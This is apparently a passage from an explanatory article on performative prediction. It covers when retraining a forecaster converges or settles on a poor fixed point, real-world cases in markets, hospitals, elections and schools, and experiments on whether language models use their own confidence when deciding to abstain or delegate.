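With w = ½ and b = −1.2, each round multiplies the error by −0.1, so its size shrinks tenfold. Averaging with equal weights converges for any slope between −3 and 1, and giving the new value a smaller weight converges for steeper negative slopes too. The gradient step in the credit simulation is the same kind of correction. For squared error, a step of size η gives the new accuracy a weight of 2η.

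When the slope is above 1, averaging only slows the confidence's movement away from the fixed point, because the multiplier is still greater than 1 for every positive weight. This third case occurs at 0.60 on the S-shaped curve, where the slope is 2. From 0.61, half-and-half averaging gives 0.615, 0.6225 and 0.634, and the confidence eventually reaches 0.80. To hold the model at 0.60, the engineer would have to correct in the wrong direction, lowering the confidence whenever accuracy was above it.

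### When retraining fails to find a stable model

Plain recalibration does not settle under a threshold gate, even though the gate's response curve is flat nearly everywhere. In the double-check example, a report of 0.60 leads to an accuracy of 0.75, and a report of 0.75 leads to an accuracy of 0.60, so the corrected report alternates between the two. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same response as Dawid's rule for rain, in which retraining yields 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

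If the curve is continuous but steep, it still has at least one fixed point, which the engineer can find by bisection instead of repeated recalibration. The engineer can try a confidence of 0.50, see whether accuracy is above or below it, and keep halving the interval that must contain a fixed point. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about 0.001, however steep the curve is, if each accuracy measurement is precise enough.

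With many interacting predictions, there is no such shortcut. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete as soon as εβ/γ is slightly above 1, even for squared error and a linear response. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. This difficulty doesn't affect a calibrator that adjusts one number, but it could affect one that sets separate confidences for thousands of kinds of question, if changing one confidence affects accuracy on the others.

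### A stable model can be the worst one

Suppose a model puts in more effort when it reads a higher confidence, so that its accuracy at confidence c is a(c) = 0.05 + 0.9c. The slope of 0.9 satisfies the theorem's condition, so recalibration must converge to the only fixed point, 0.50. At a confidence of 0.90 the model is right 86% of the time, so it is slightly overconfident. As the engineer corrects the confidence to 0.86, then to 0.824 and 0.792, accuracy falls too, and both approach 0.50. At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only half the time and has a Brier score of 0.25. If the engineer had set the confidence to 1.00 and left it there, the model would have been right 95% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.05.

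The performative risk on this curve is 0.05 + 0.8c − 0.8c². It is dome-shaped with its peak at 0.50, so the corrections lead to the worst constant confidence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can have this shape even when retraining is certain to converge. They also show that stable and optimal models can't be far apart if the response is weak. For one yes-or-no forecast under squared error, their bound on the distance is ε. The two are therefore within five points of each other when the response curve has a slope of 0.05, but for a slope of 0.9 the bound is 90 points, which rules out very little.

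As with Perdomo's mixture, the data collected at 0.50 don't reveal the problem. On those data, a constant confidence of 1.00 would have a squared error of 0.50, twice the error of the model in use. Accuracy would rise and the error would fall to 0.05 only after the switch to 1.00. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting current data better, from steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the feedback the developer gets never contradicts the model's predictions.

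The optimal model may not even be calibrated. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the forecast. If both influences have a strength of 0.2, then for one of the feature's two values the stable model forecasts heads with 75% probability, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83.3%, nearly seven points above the 76.7% rate at which heads then comes up. Squared error is normally lowest when the forecast matches the true probability, but here the optimal model's error is slightly lower than the stable model's, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

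A developer may also care more about right answers than about good forecasts. On the curve a(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c, the model gets 60% of answers right at the stable confidence of 0.60, but would get 90% right if the displayed confidence were zero. A displayed zero would be useless as an estimate, but it would make the model work harder. Kim and Perdomo treat forecasting and steering as two objectives with different loss functions. They prove that one predictor can supply near-optimal decisions for many such objectives if it estimates the outcome under each possible prediction. Their method learns this predictor from data with randomly assigned predictions.

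### Stability without a limit on the response

For several years, guarantees that retraining would settle down held only if the model's influence on the data was weak and varied smoothly. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo call such restrictions "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice". Perdomo had already avoided them by using randomized forecasts, but only for yes-or-no outcomes and inputs that don't react to the model. Farina and Perdomo's *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes those limits too.

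Farina and Perdomo's result concerns no-regret algorithms, which update a model after every observation. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight, and "no regret" means that regret divided by the number of rounds, T, tends to zero. They prove that a uniform random mixture of the T models the algorithm produces is then stable up to an error of regret/T, meaning that no single model would do better by more than regret/T on the data the mixture generates.

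The proof works because these algorithms already have a guarantee against an opponent who sees the current model before choosing the next loss. Data that react to the model cannot produce worse losses than such an opponent could choose. Each observed loss also differs from its average, but this noise cancels in expectation.

One such algorithm is retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch. Suppose the engineer in the double-check example starts at 0.60 and sets each new confidence to the average accuracy over all earlier rounds. The next confidences are 0.75, 0.675, 0.70, 0.675, 0.69, 0.70, 0.686 and so on. They approach 0.70 instead of alternating between 0.60 and 0.75. For squared error on the scale from 0 to 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the instability is (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 answers. The individual reports are still wrong, as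 they are in the mixture of 0.69 and 0.70.

Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to several models that influence each other's data. An earlier result for this setting required the squares of the models' εβ/γ values to sum to less than 1. If each model has a value of 0.5, three models meet that condition but four don't. The new theorem holds without this condition, as long as each model learns with a no-regret algorithm.

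These results guarantee a stable solution, but not a good one. On the curve a(c) = 0.05 + 0.9c, a no-regret algorithm also moves toward 0.50, the worst constant. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can maximize performative risk, and they leave open which conditions on the response would prevent this.

### What retraining preserves when the feedback is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks where retraining leads when a model's influence on the data is large. In the simplest version, the average outcome for an input x is

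s(x) + b·f(x),

where f(x) is the prediction, b is the strength of the feedback and s(x) is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, s(x) could be a video's quality, while b·f(x) is the extra watch time that a video gets because the site predicted a long watch time and displayed it prominently. For a single confidence this is a straight response curve with slope b.

Hardt adds a penalty δ·f(x)² to the squared error, which pulls predictions towards zero. Retraining then gives

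fₜ₊₁(x) = (s(x) + b·fₜ(x)) / (1 + δ),

and it converges if and only if |b| < 1 + δ, unless it starts at the fixed point. A large enough penalty can therefore tame feedback of any strength, at the price of wrong levels. Suppose b is 1.5, δ is 1, and two videos have signals of 1 and 2 minutes. The predictions settle at 2 and 4 minutes, while visitors actually watch for 4 and 8. The site has the order right and is off by a factor of two on both videos.

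Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. For a confidence estimate, that would mean good discrimination but poor calibration. The penalty has this effect on the curve a(c) = 1.32 − 1.2c. With δ = 1, the swings die out, but the confidence settles at 0.41, where the model is right 82% of the time. Half-and-half averaging also stops the swings, and the confidence settles at the correct value of 0.60. Anagnostides and colleagues likewise warn that a stronger penalty can remove the meaningful stable points.

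A second method rescales the predictor to a fixed size after each round, so that only the relative sizes of its predictions matter. With a signal of strength α and positive feedback of strength b, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictor and the signal by at most b/(α + b). If a click depends 90% on a platform's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality, this factor is 0.9, and retraining still eventually recovers the quality ranking.

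This assumes that feedback is equally strong for all inputs. Hardt also works out the case where the slope b differs between inputs, which can change how they rank. If one kind of question has a signal of 0.3 and a slope of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.4 and a slope of zero, plain retraining settles at 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Both numbers are correct, but the kind with the weaker signal now ranks first.

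Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text written by earlier models. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text, the gap between the model's next-token probabilities and those of real text is multiplied by λ each round. With 90% model-written text, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add new text in the same proportions, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^−0.1. Shrinking it to a tenth takes more than ten billion rounds, assuming the first pool was as large as one round's additions.

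Token entropy depends on these probabilities, so in this model it too would approach its value for real text. The calculation assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, repeated training on generated text can lose the rarer parts of the distribution, a failure called model collapse. The loop is also simpler than that of a model acting on its confidence, because the developer chooses λ, which serves as the slope and can't exceed 1.

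### The slope has to come from measurement

None of these theorems gives the slope for an actual language model. They take the distribution map as given and derive what retraining will do, so they apply both to a model that is unaffected by its confidence, where the slope is zero, and to one that overreacts to it.

If the response is a straight line, two corrections are enough to recover it. Hardt calculates the slope by dividing the second change in the prediction by the first. On the steep curve in the table, the confidence goes from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.672, so the slope is 0.132/(−0.11) = −1.2 and the fixed point is 0.60. If the response is curved, the calculation can miss other fixed points. On the S-shaped curve, the values 0.61, 0.62 and 0.64 give a slope of 2 and correctly locate a fixed point at 0.60, but they don't reveal the better one at 0.80. Hardt also notes that the ratio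 no longer isolates the feedback if the model or its users change between rounds for other reasons.

Sampling error is a further problem. With 1,000 answers per round, the slope of −1.2 would have a standard error of about 0.2, so we could hardly tell from the data whether the loop settles. An experiment that sets the confidence directly gives a more precise estimate because it can use values that are far apart. Showing 0.3 for 1,000 answers and 0.8 for another 1,000 reduces the standard error of the average slope to about 0.045. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) provides confidence intervals for stable models, but these depend on the old limit on sensitivity. For optimal models, its method fits the response with a curve from a family that the analyst chooses in advance.

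The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A model that rereads its earlier estimates in a long conversation may violate this assumption, because its accuracy can depend on all of those estimates, not just the latest. Farina and Perdomo prove a version of their theorem for data that depend arbitrarily on the full history, but its guarantee is weaker. No fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data from the rounds that took place, but the estimates themselves may never settle.

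## Forecasts that changed their outcomes outside AI

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how strongly an outcome responds to a forecast, so they don't have to estimate it. Economists in Amsterdam did this in February 2003 with thirteen artificial markets, described in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004). The price in each market depended only on the participants' forecasts and a little random noise. Six participants in each market forecast the next price 50 times in a row and earned up to half a euro for each accurate forecast. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the pricing rule or anyone else's forecasts.

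### Markets where the forecasts set the price

If f is the average of the six forecasts, the price in six of the markets was

p = 60 − (20/21)(f − 60) + noise,

and in the other seven it was

p = 60 + (20/21)(f − 60) + noise.

The first rule imitates a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price grow more and push the price down. The second imitates a stock market, where investors who expect a high price buy more and push it up. The rules have slopes of about −0.95 and +0.95, and each has its only fixed point at 60. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

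Both slopes just meet the condition under which repeated correction settles down. If all the participants had used the last price as their next forecast, the price's distance from 60 would have shrunk by about 5% per round in both kinds of market, halving in 14 rounds. In the experiment, the price settled close to 60 with negative feedback, in most groups well before the tenth round. With positive feedback, the participants' forecasts came together within two or three rounds, but at the wrong price, which then drifted slowly above and below 60. In most of these groups the swings were getting smaller, so the markets might have settled in a longer experiment.

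A shared mistake leads to a much larger error under negative feedback than under positive feedback. If all six participants forecast 70, the price with negative feedback is about 50.5, so everyone is wrong by 19.5. With positive feedback the price is about 69.5, and the error of 0.5 is no larger than the usual noise. *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and Almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria* (Hommes, 2013) calls such prices "almost self-fulfilling", since participants have little reason to abandon a forecast that is nearly right.

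Hommes also fitted a model in which participants switch between simple forecasting rules according to how well each has worked. With negative feedback, more than 90% of the simulated market was using the same rule within 20 rounds, one that gives the last price a weight of 0.65 and the previous forecast a weight of 0.35. The same averaging stabilizes recalibration on a steep downward curve. With this rule, each round leaves only about 27% of the distance from 60, compared with 95% for repeating the last price. With positive feedback, it would leave 97%. Rules that extend the latest trend predicted best under positive feedback, and their use kept the price swinging.

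Positive feedback can also produce bubbles and crashes. In a related experiment, participants forecast a stock price two periods ahead, and in one market the price rose above 900, although dividends and interest rates implied a value of 60. The price then hit a ceiling set by the experimenters and crashed. Earlier markets of this type included computerized traders that always predicted 60 and whose influence on the price grew as it moved away from 60. Hommes shows no such bubble in those markets. Evans, Hommes and colleagues found that longer forecast horizons also stabilize prices by weakening the feedback, and markets with even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters converged.

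Even with negative feedback, prices in some crop-market experiments kept fluctuating when the underlying model was strongly unstable (Hommes, 2017, *From Self-Fulfilling Mistakes to Behavioral Learning Equilibria*).

The Amsterdam design isolates the effect of the feedback's sign, because the two price rules were otherwise almost identical. It can't show how strongly real farmers or investors respond to forecasts, since the experimenters wrote the response into the rules. It does show that accurate forecasts reveal little about the loop. After the opening rounds, nearly all forecasts in both kinds of market were within 5% of the price, and almost all participants earned close to the maximum. Recognizing that the positive-feedback prices were wrong requires knowing that the fixed point is 60.

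### Medical scores that improve when patients do worse

Hospital forecasts can change patients' care in ways that make the predicted outcome less likely or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each. A high readmission score can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, which makes the score look wrong. Doctors can also withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high mortality score, and the patient's death then makes the score look right even if the patient could have survived.

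Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, used proofs and simulations rather than patient records to work out when the usual accuracy measures miss such harm. In their main example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, then decides to reserve it for patients with a good survival forecast. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, but patients who have them get worse forecasts. The hospital therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who benefited most.

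The table gives invented numbers for this example and for an opposite one, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Each risk group contains half the patients.

| | Radiotherapy | Heart drug |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | treat everyone | treat no one |
| New policy | treat only slow-growing tumours | treat only high-risk patients |
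| Group whose treatment changes | survival falls from 50% to 20% | heart attacks fall from 40% to 15% |
| Other group | survival stays at 70% | heart attacks stay at 10% |
| AUROC of the forecast | rises from 0.60 to 0.75 | falls from 0.70 to 0.56 |

The radiotherapy forecast ranks patients better than before because those with a poor forecast now die more often. The heart forecast ranks patients worse than before because the drug worked, much as AUROC falls when a gate's retries succeed. A hospital that kept whichever model had the higher AUROC would keep the harmful radiotherapy model and drop the useful heart model. In the simulations of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUROC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 in some cases, even when the treatment helped patients on average.

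A change in AUROC is still informative if the analyst knows how the hospital treated patients before it used the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues distinguish four situations by whether the predicted event is good or bad and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. A rise in AUROC indicates harm in two of them and benefit in the other two. This holds only under strict assumptions, including that there are just two kinds of patient and that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend the method for evaluating new models.

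Checking calibration does detect the change in outcomes. In the radiotherapy example the old forecast of 50% survival is now 30 points too high, and in the heart example the forecast of 40% risk is 25 points too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. Performative forecasts can still be correct, because a fixed point only has to match the outcomes that follow the response to the forecast.

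Both examples fit a scheme by Henshel, which Patomäki reproduces in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*. In this scheme, a self-fulfilling tendency makes predicted rankings more accurate, but its effect on the accuracy of exact numbers is uncertain because the outcome can overshoot. A self-defeating tendency makes both less accurate. The second rule doesn't always hold for forecasts that were wrong to begin with. If a model puts the risk at 30% when it is really 50%, and treatment prompted by the forecast lowers it to 30%, the forecast will appear accurate.

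### Election forecasts and turnout

A public forecast can change an election by changing who votes, but only if it affects one side's supporters more than the other's. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, mainly tested whether forecasts affect voting at all. They first showed 4,151 people a poll-based forecast for an invented Senate race, either as an expected vote share or as the matching probability of winning. A 55% vote share matched an 87% chance of winning. People who saw "55%" expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw "87%" expected 64.6%. About 93% of people in both groups said they would vote.

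Westwood and colleagues then ran an online game in which 1,171 participants joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Members of the winning team gained $2, and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, participants saw a randomly chosen probability that their team would win. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when this probability was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2).

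The number was random, so the forecast, rather than the team's real prospects, caused the drop in voting. But the game doesn't show that a forecast makes itself wrong, because the result is the same if supporters of the favourite and of the underdog stay at home equally often. The survey offers some evidence that the two groups differ, since probabilities raised people's certainty more when their preferred candidate was ahead.

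The game is also only weak evidence that vote shares are safer to publish than probabilities. Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the displayed vote share, but they varied the share only between 40% and 60%, so their estimate was imprecise. The estimated effect per point was 0.13, close to the 0.17 for probabilities.

Critics objected to applying the game's results to real elections, and Gelman (2020) reviewed the exchange in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, argued that the experiment had found people underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman couldn't find this result in the paper, but the paper does report that people who read "87%" put the chance of victory at about 70% on average. The same people expected a landslide, so they were underconfident about who would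 win and overconfident about the margin. These findings don't show which of the two matters for turnout.

Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, reported no significant effect on voting intentions across four studies with 854 people (p = 0.13). A member of the *Projecting Confidence* team replied that intentions aren't very informative when nearly everyone says they will vote. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to settle anything and was undecided about whether forecasts could swing an election.

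Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the mainland's exit polls had come out. This is probably an upper limit on the effect of ordinary forecasts, because an exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast made weeks earlier. Trials that mailed postcards about a close race found no effect, although the researchers couldn't tell who had read them.

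On election night in 2018, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial counts briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. The party's odds on the betting site PredictIt went above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The error helps separate the forecast's effect from the effect of the news, because an accurate forecast and the market might both be responding to the same news. But traders could also have misread the partial counts themselves, and this was a single evening. Even if the forecast did move the markets, it changed people's expectations and not the election result.

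### School warnings that may have changed little

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The department wanted schools to help students with low estimates so that those forecasts would not come true. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether this worked.

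The department added a margin of about 0.03 to each estimate and labelled the student "high risk" if the result was below 0.785. A student with an estimate of 0.754 therefore got the label, while one with 0.756 got "moderate risk". Such students are nearly identical on average, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to the label. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Among 1,888 students close to the threshold, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1).

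The first estimate, if accurate, would be a large benefit, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no effect. Reliably detecting a 4.8-point effect would require roughly four times as many students near the threshold.

The estimates ranked about 215,000 students fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but they consistently understated graduation. Among White students with an estimate of about 0.35, some 80% graduated on time. Most of this 45-point gap must come from the model itself, unless the label helped students far below the threshold many times more than those close to it, for whom the effect was about 5 percentage points. On their own, the accuracy figures could have suggested that the warnings worked, because effective warnings would also make students do better than forecast and would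 lower the AUROC, which was 0.86 in an earlier evaluation.

It is also unclear what the schools did with the warnings. About two thirds of districts regularly logged on to see them, and the department recommended, but didn't require, that schools attend to high-risk students first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help the students got, so the small effect could mean that the help didn't work or that many students never received any. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also found that graduation depended heavily on a student's school and district, which labeling an individual student doesn't change.

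Randomized trials of warning systems elsewhere also found modest effects. In 2014 the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to introduce one. According to a summary by Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, chronic absenteeism was slightly lower in those schools after a year and other outcomes were unchanged. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), however, also reports a reduction in course failure from the same trial. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. These trials measure the effect of introducing a warning system, whereas the Wisconsin comparison measures the effect of one label in schools that already had a system.

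### Withholding some of the forecasts

Once people have acted on a forecast, the outcome no longer shows whether the forecast was good. Suppose three hospitals use a score that gives certain patients a 40% chance of readmission. At each hospital, 25% of these patients are readmitted. Each hospital also computes the score for a random group of similar patients but hides it from their doctors.

| Hospital | Readmitted, score shown | Readmitted, score hidden | What happened |
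|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 40% | The score was right, and showing it prevented 15 readmissions per 100 patients |
| B | 25% | 25% | The score was too high, and showing it changed nothing |
| C | 25% | 15% | The score was much too high, and showing it caused 10 extra readmissions per 100 patients |

Without the hidden scores, the three hospitals would have identical records. Outcomes for patients with hidden scores show how accurate the forecast is when nobody responds to it, and the difference between their outcomes and those of patients with visible scores is the effect of the response. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is a weaker substitute, because other policies and trends may also have changed.

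Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which gives only some caregivers access to the model and compares outcomes between the two groups' patients. Randomizing by caregiver has a practical advantage over hiding individual patients' scores, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently too. The outcomes of patients with hidden scores would then be a poor guide to what happens without the model.

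Researchers who hide a forecast can compare the model's own number only with no number, so they can't trace the whole response curve. The voting game could trace it by using random numbers, but few hospitals would give doctors deliberately false risk scores. The Wisconsin method needs no false scores because it uses an existing threshold, but it measures the response only near that threshold.

### When the forecaster is also the responder

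In the clinics, elections and schools, one party makes the forecast and another responds to it. The market participants also only made forecasts, which a fixed rule turned into prices. Because the forecast and the response are separate, a hospital can store a score without showing it to the doctor, who will then act as if it didn't exist. With a software gate around a language model, an engineer can similarly record the model's confidence and switch off the retry for a random share of the questions.

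A model that reads its own estimate is harder to separate from its forecast. Deleting the line "confidence: 40%" from the context prevents the model from reading the number. But the activations that led the model to write 40% depended on the question and the draft answer. Both are still in the context, so similar activations may make the model more likely to check its work even without the number. Comparing runs with and without the line therefore measures the effect of the written number, not of the model's uncertainty as a whole.

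A doctor can also learn something from a risk score, because the score may draw on thousands of earlier patients. A model's own estimate comes from the same weights and question as its answer, so reading the estimate back may add no information. If so, a flat response curve would be unsurprising, and we can't use the medical and school cases to judge whether to expect one.

Experiments on language models have one large advantage, however. A researcher can rerun a model on the same question from the same starting point and change only the number in its input, whereas a school can't send the same student through eighth grade twice, once with each label.

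## Experiments on whether models act on their own confidence

A feedback loop needs something that acts on the estimate. When software does this, as in the double-check example, an engineer can read the rule in the code. But a language model may also decline a question or pass it on without an explicit rule, and researchers then have to infer from its behaviour whether its confidence affected the decision.

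Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. They gave the questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B and studied when the models chose not to answer. (They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.)

### Declining to answer

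In the first phase, the model had to pick one of four options, and Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to its choice. These probabilities were much too high, so the researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale them until they roughly matched the share of right answers. The model couldn't abstain in this phase, so the decision to abstain can't have influenced this calibrated confidence.

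The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and recommended abstaining if in doubt, although every question had one. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%.

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic model, in which the chance of abstaining is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁c + β₂d)).

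Here c is the confidence from the first phase, and d measures how easy the question is, as the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered it correctly. With confidence as the only predictor, β₁ for GPT-4o was −4.87, with a standard error of 0.47. When the model is about equally likely to answer or abstain, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence therefore lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

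The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. Kumaran and colleagues put it at 77% for GPT-4o, but the exact figure is doubtful. The coefficients from their regression on confidence alone give a threshold of 56% (2.746/4.871), while those from the regression with all predictors give about 77%. Two fits to the same 1,000 decisions shouldn't be 20 points apart. But the slopes are similar in both fits, so the evidence that confidence influences abstention is stronger than the evidence for where the threshold lies.

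Confidence might predict abstention only because it reflects some feature of the question. Kumaran and colleagues tested three such features: difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and a numerical summary of its wording and topic. When the statistical model included all three, the standardized effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any of them. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Adding the three features raised this only to 0.139.

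The abstentions were also poorly targeted. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of questions when it had to answer them all, and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. If the option to abstain didn't change its other answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

### Changing confidence from inside the model

The evidence so far is correlational. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly, using a technique called activation steering. They selected 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the two were close. They averaged the model's activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Adding this direction while the model reads the last token of the prompt should make it more confident, and subtracting it should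 make it less confident.

On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. From the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, right answers rose from about 20 to 50 and wrong answers from about 14 to 43. About half of the 60 or so additional answers were right, so even at the strongest low-confidence setting, Gemma was only slightly better than random selection at picking questions it would answer correctly.

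The steering direction probably contains more than confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues built it from the gap between the best answer and the abstention option (option 5), so it may also contain a direct inclination to abstain. They took it from the abstention test because a steering direction should come from the situation in which it will be used. But a direction taken from the first phase, which had no option 5, would have better separated the effect of confidence from the effect of a direct inclination to abstain.

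Kumaran and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Steering could move probability from the abstention option to the real answers, or it could change the decision rule, so that Gemma abstains more or less often at the same confidence. Each unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. The shift in probability accounted for 0.55 of this (67%), and the change in the decision rule for 0.22 (26%). Controlling for difficulty raised the probability shift's share to 71%.

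The 67% figure is less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every real answer. The variable for the first route is the change in the probability gap between option 5 and the real answers, so it was bound to account for much of the effect, whatever caused the gap to change. The large shift in abstention is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the mediation analysis.

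### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues instructed the model to rate its confidence silently and abstain if the rating was below a threshold T, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For predicting GPT-4o's abstentions, T alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding the model's confidence from the first phase raised it to 0.241. Abstention thus depended on both the instruction and the model's own confidence, but the model didn't apply the threshold exactly.

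| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when it had to answer | 63.7% | 55.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Abstained when free to do so | 56.6% | 27.2% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Implicit threshold | 77% (doubtful) | 38% | 74% | 68% |
| Value of T at which it abstains half the time when 80% confident | 46% | 54% | 76% | 67% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would, when its confidence was 80%, keep answering until T passed 80%. All four models began abstaining at lower values of T, and GPT-4o did so more than 30 points too early. However, the 80% is the researchers' rescaled figure, and they did not observe the rating each model made silently. GPT-4o might have applied the threshold correctly to a much lower rating.

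Under the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold T reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at T = 100%. That choice favoured finding a strong threshold effect, so Gemma's result shows how the model can behave with a suitable prompt rather than how it usually behaves.

Confidence measured during this phase closely tracked the decision whether to answer. In GPT-4o, its correlation with abstention was −0.91, compared with −0.69 for confidence from the first phase. Part of this is arithmetic, since any probability assigned to option 5 is unavailable to the four answers. Developers who read confidence from token probabilities while the model is deciding whether to answer will therefore get a mixture of how likely the answer is to be right and how inclined the model is to give one.

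### Why a worse estimate can still predict the decision

Kumaran and colleagues also collected verbalized confidence. In a separate run, they showed each model the question and its first-phase answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated token probability.

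Yet the ratings improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probability, difficulty and the other controls. For GPT-4o, adding the ratings raised the pseudo-R² in the free-abstention phase from 0.153 to 0.215. Token probability also added information beyond the ratings, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

A measure can predict abstention without predicting correctness because models don't abstain on exactly the questions they would get wrong. Suppose a model gives low confidence ratings to questions about obscure prizes and abstains on them, even though it would answer them as accurately as other questions. Those ratings would predict its abstentions but not its accuracy.

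Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the process by which the model evaluates its answers is partly separate from the one that generates them, though they note that their data don't establish this. They also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. The activations predicted both token probability and verbalized confidence, and they predicted later abstentions much better than the two measures combined, so each measure captures only part of what the decision depends on.

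This experiment can't show that the written rating influences anything. Kumaran and colleagues collected the rating in a separate run, so it wasn't in the context when the model decided whether to abstain. The rating and the decision must have had a common source.

### Passing a question to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (presented at ICLR 2026), Ackerman (2025) had models play the Delegate Game instead of asking for their confidence. In the game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, aiming to get as many right answers for the team as possible. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions that shows how good the teammate is. Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, with a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each. Each model had already answered every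 question without a teammate in a separate baseline test.

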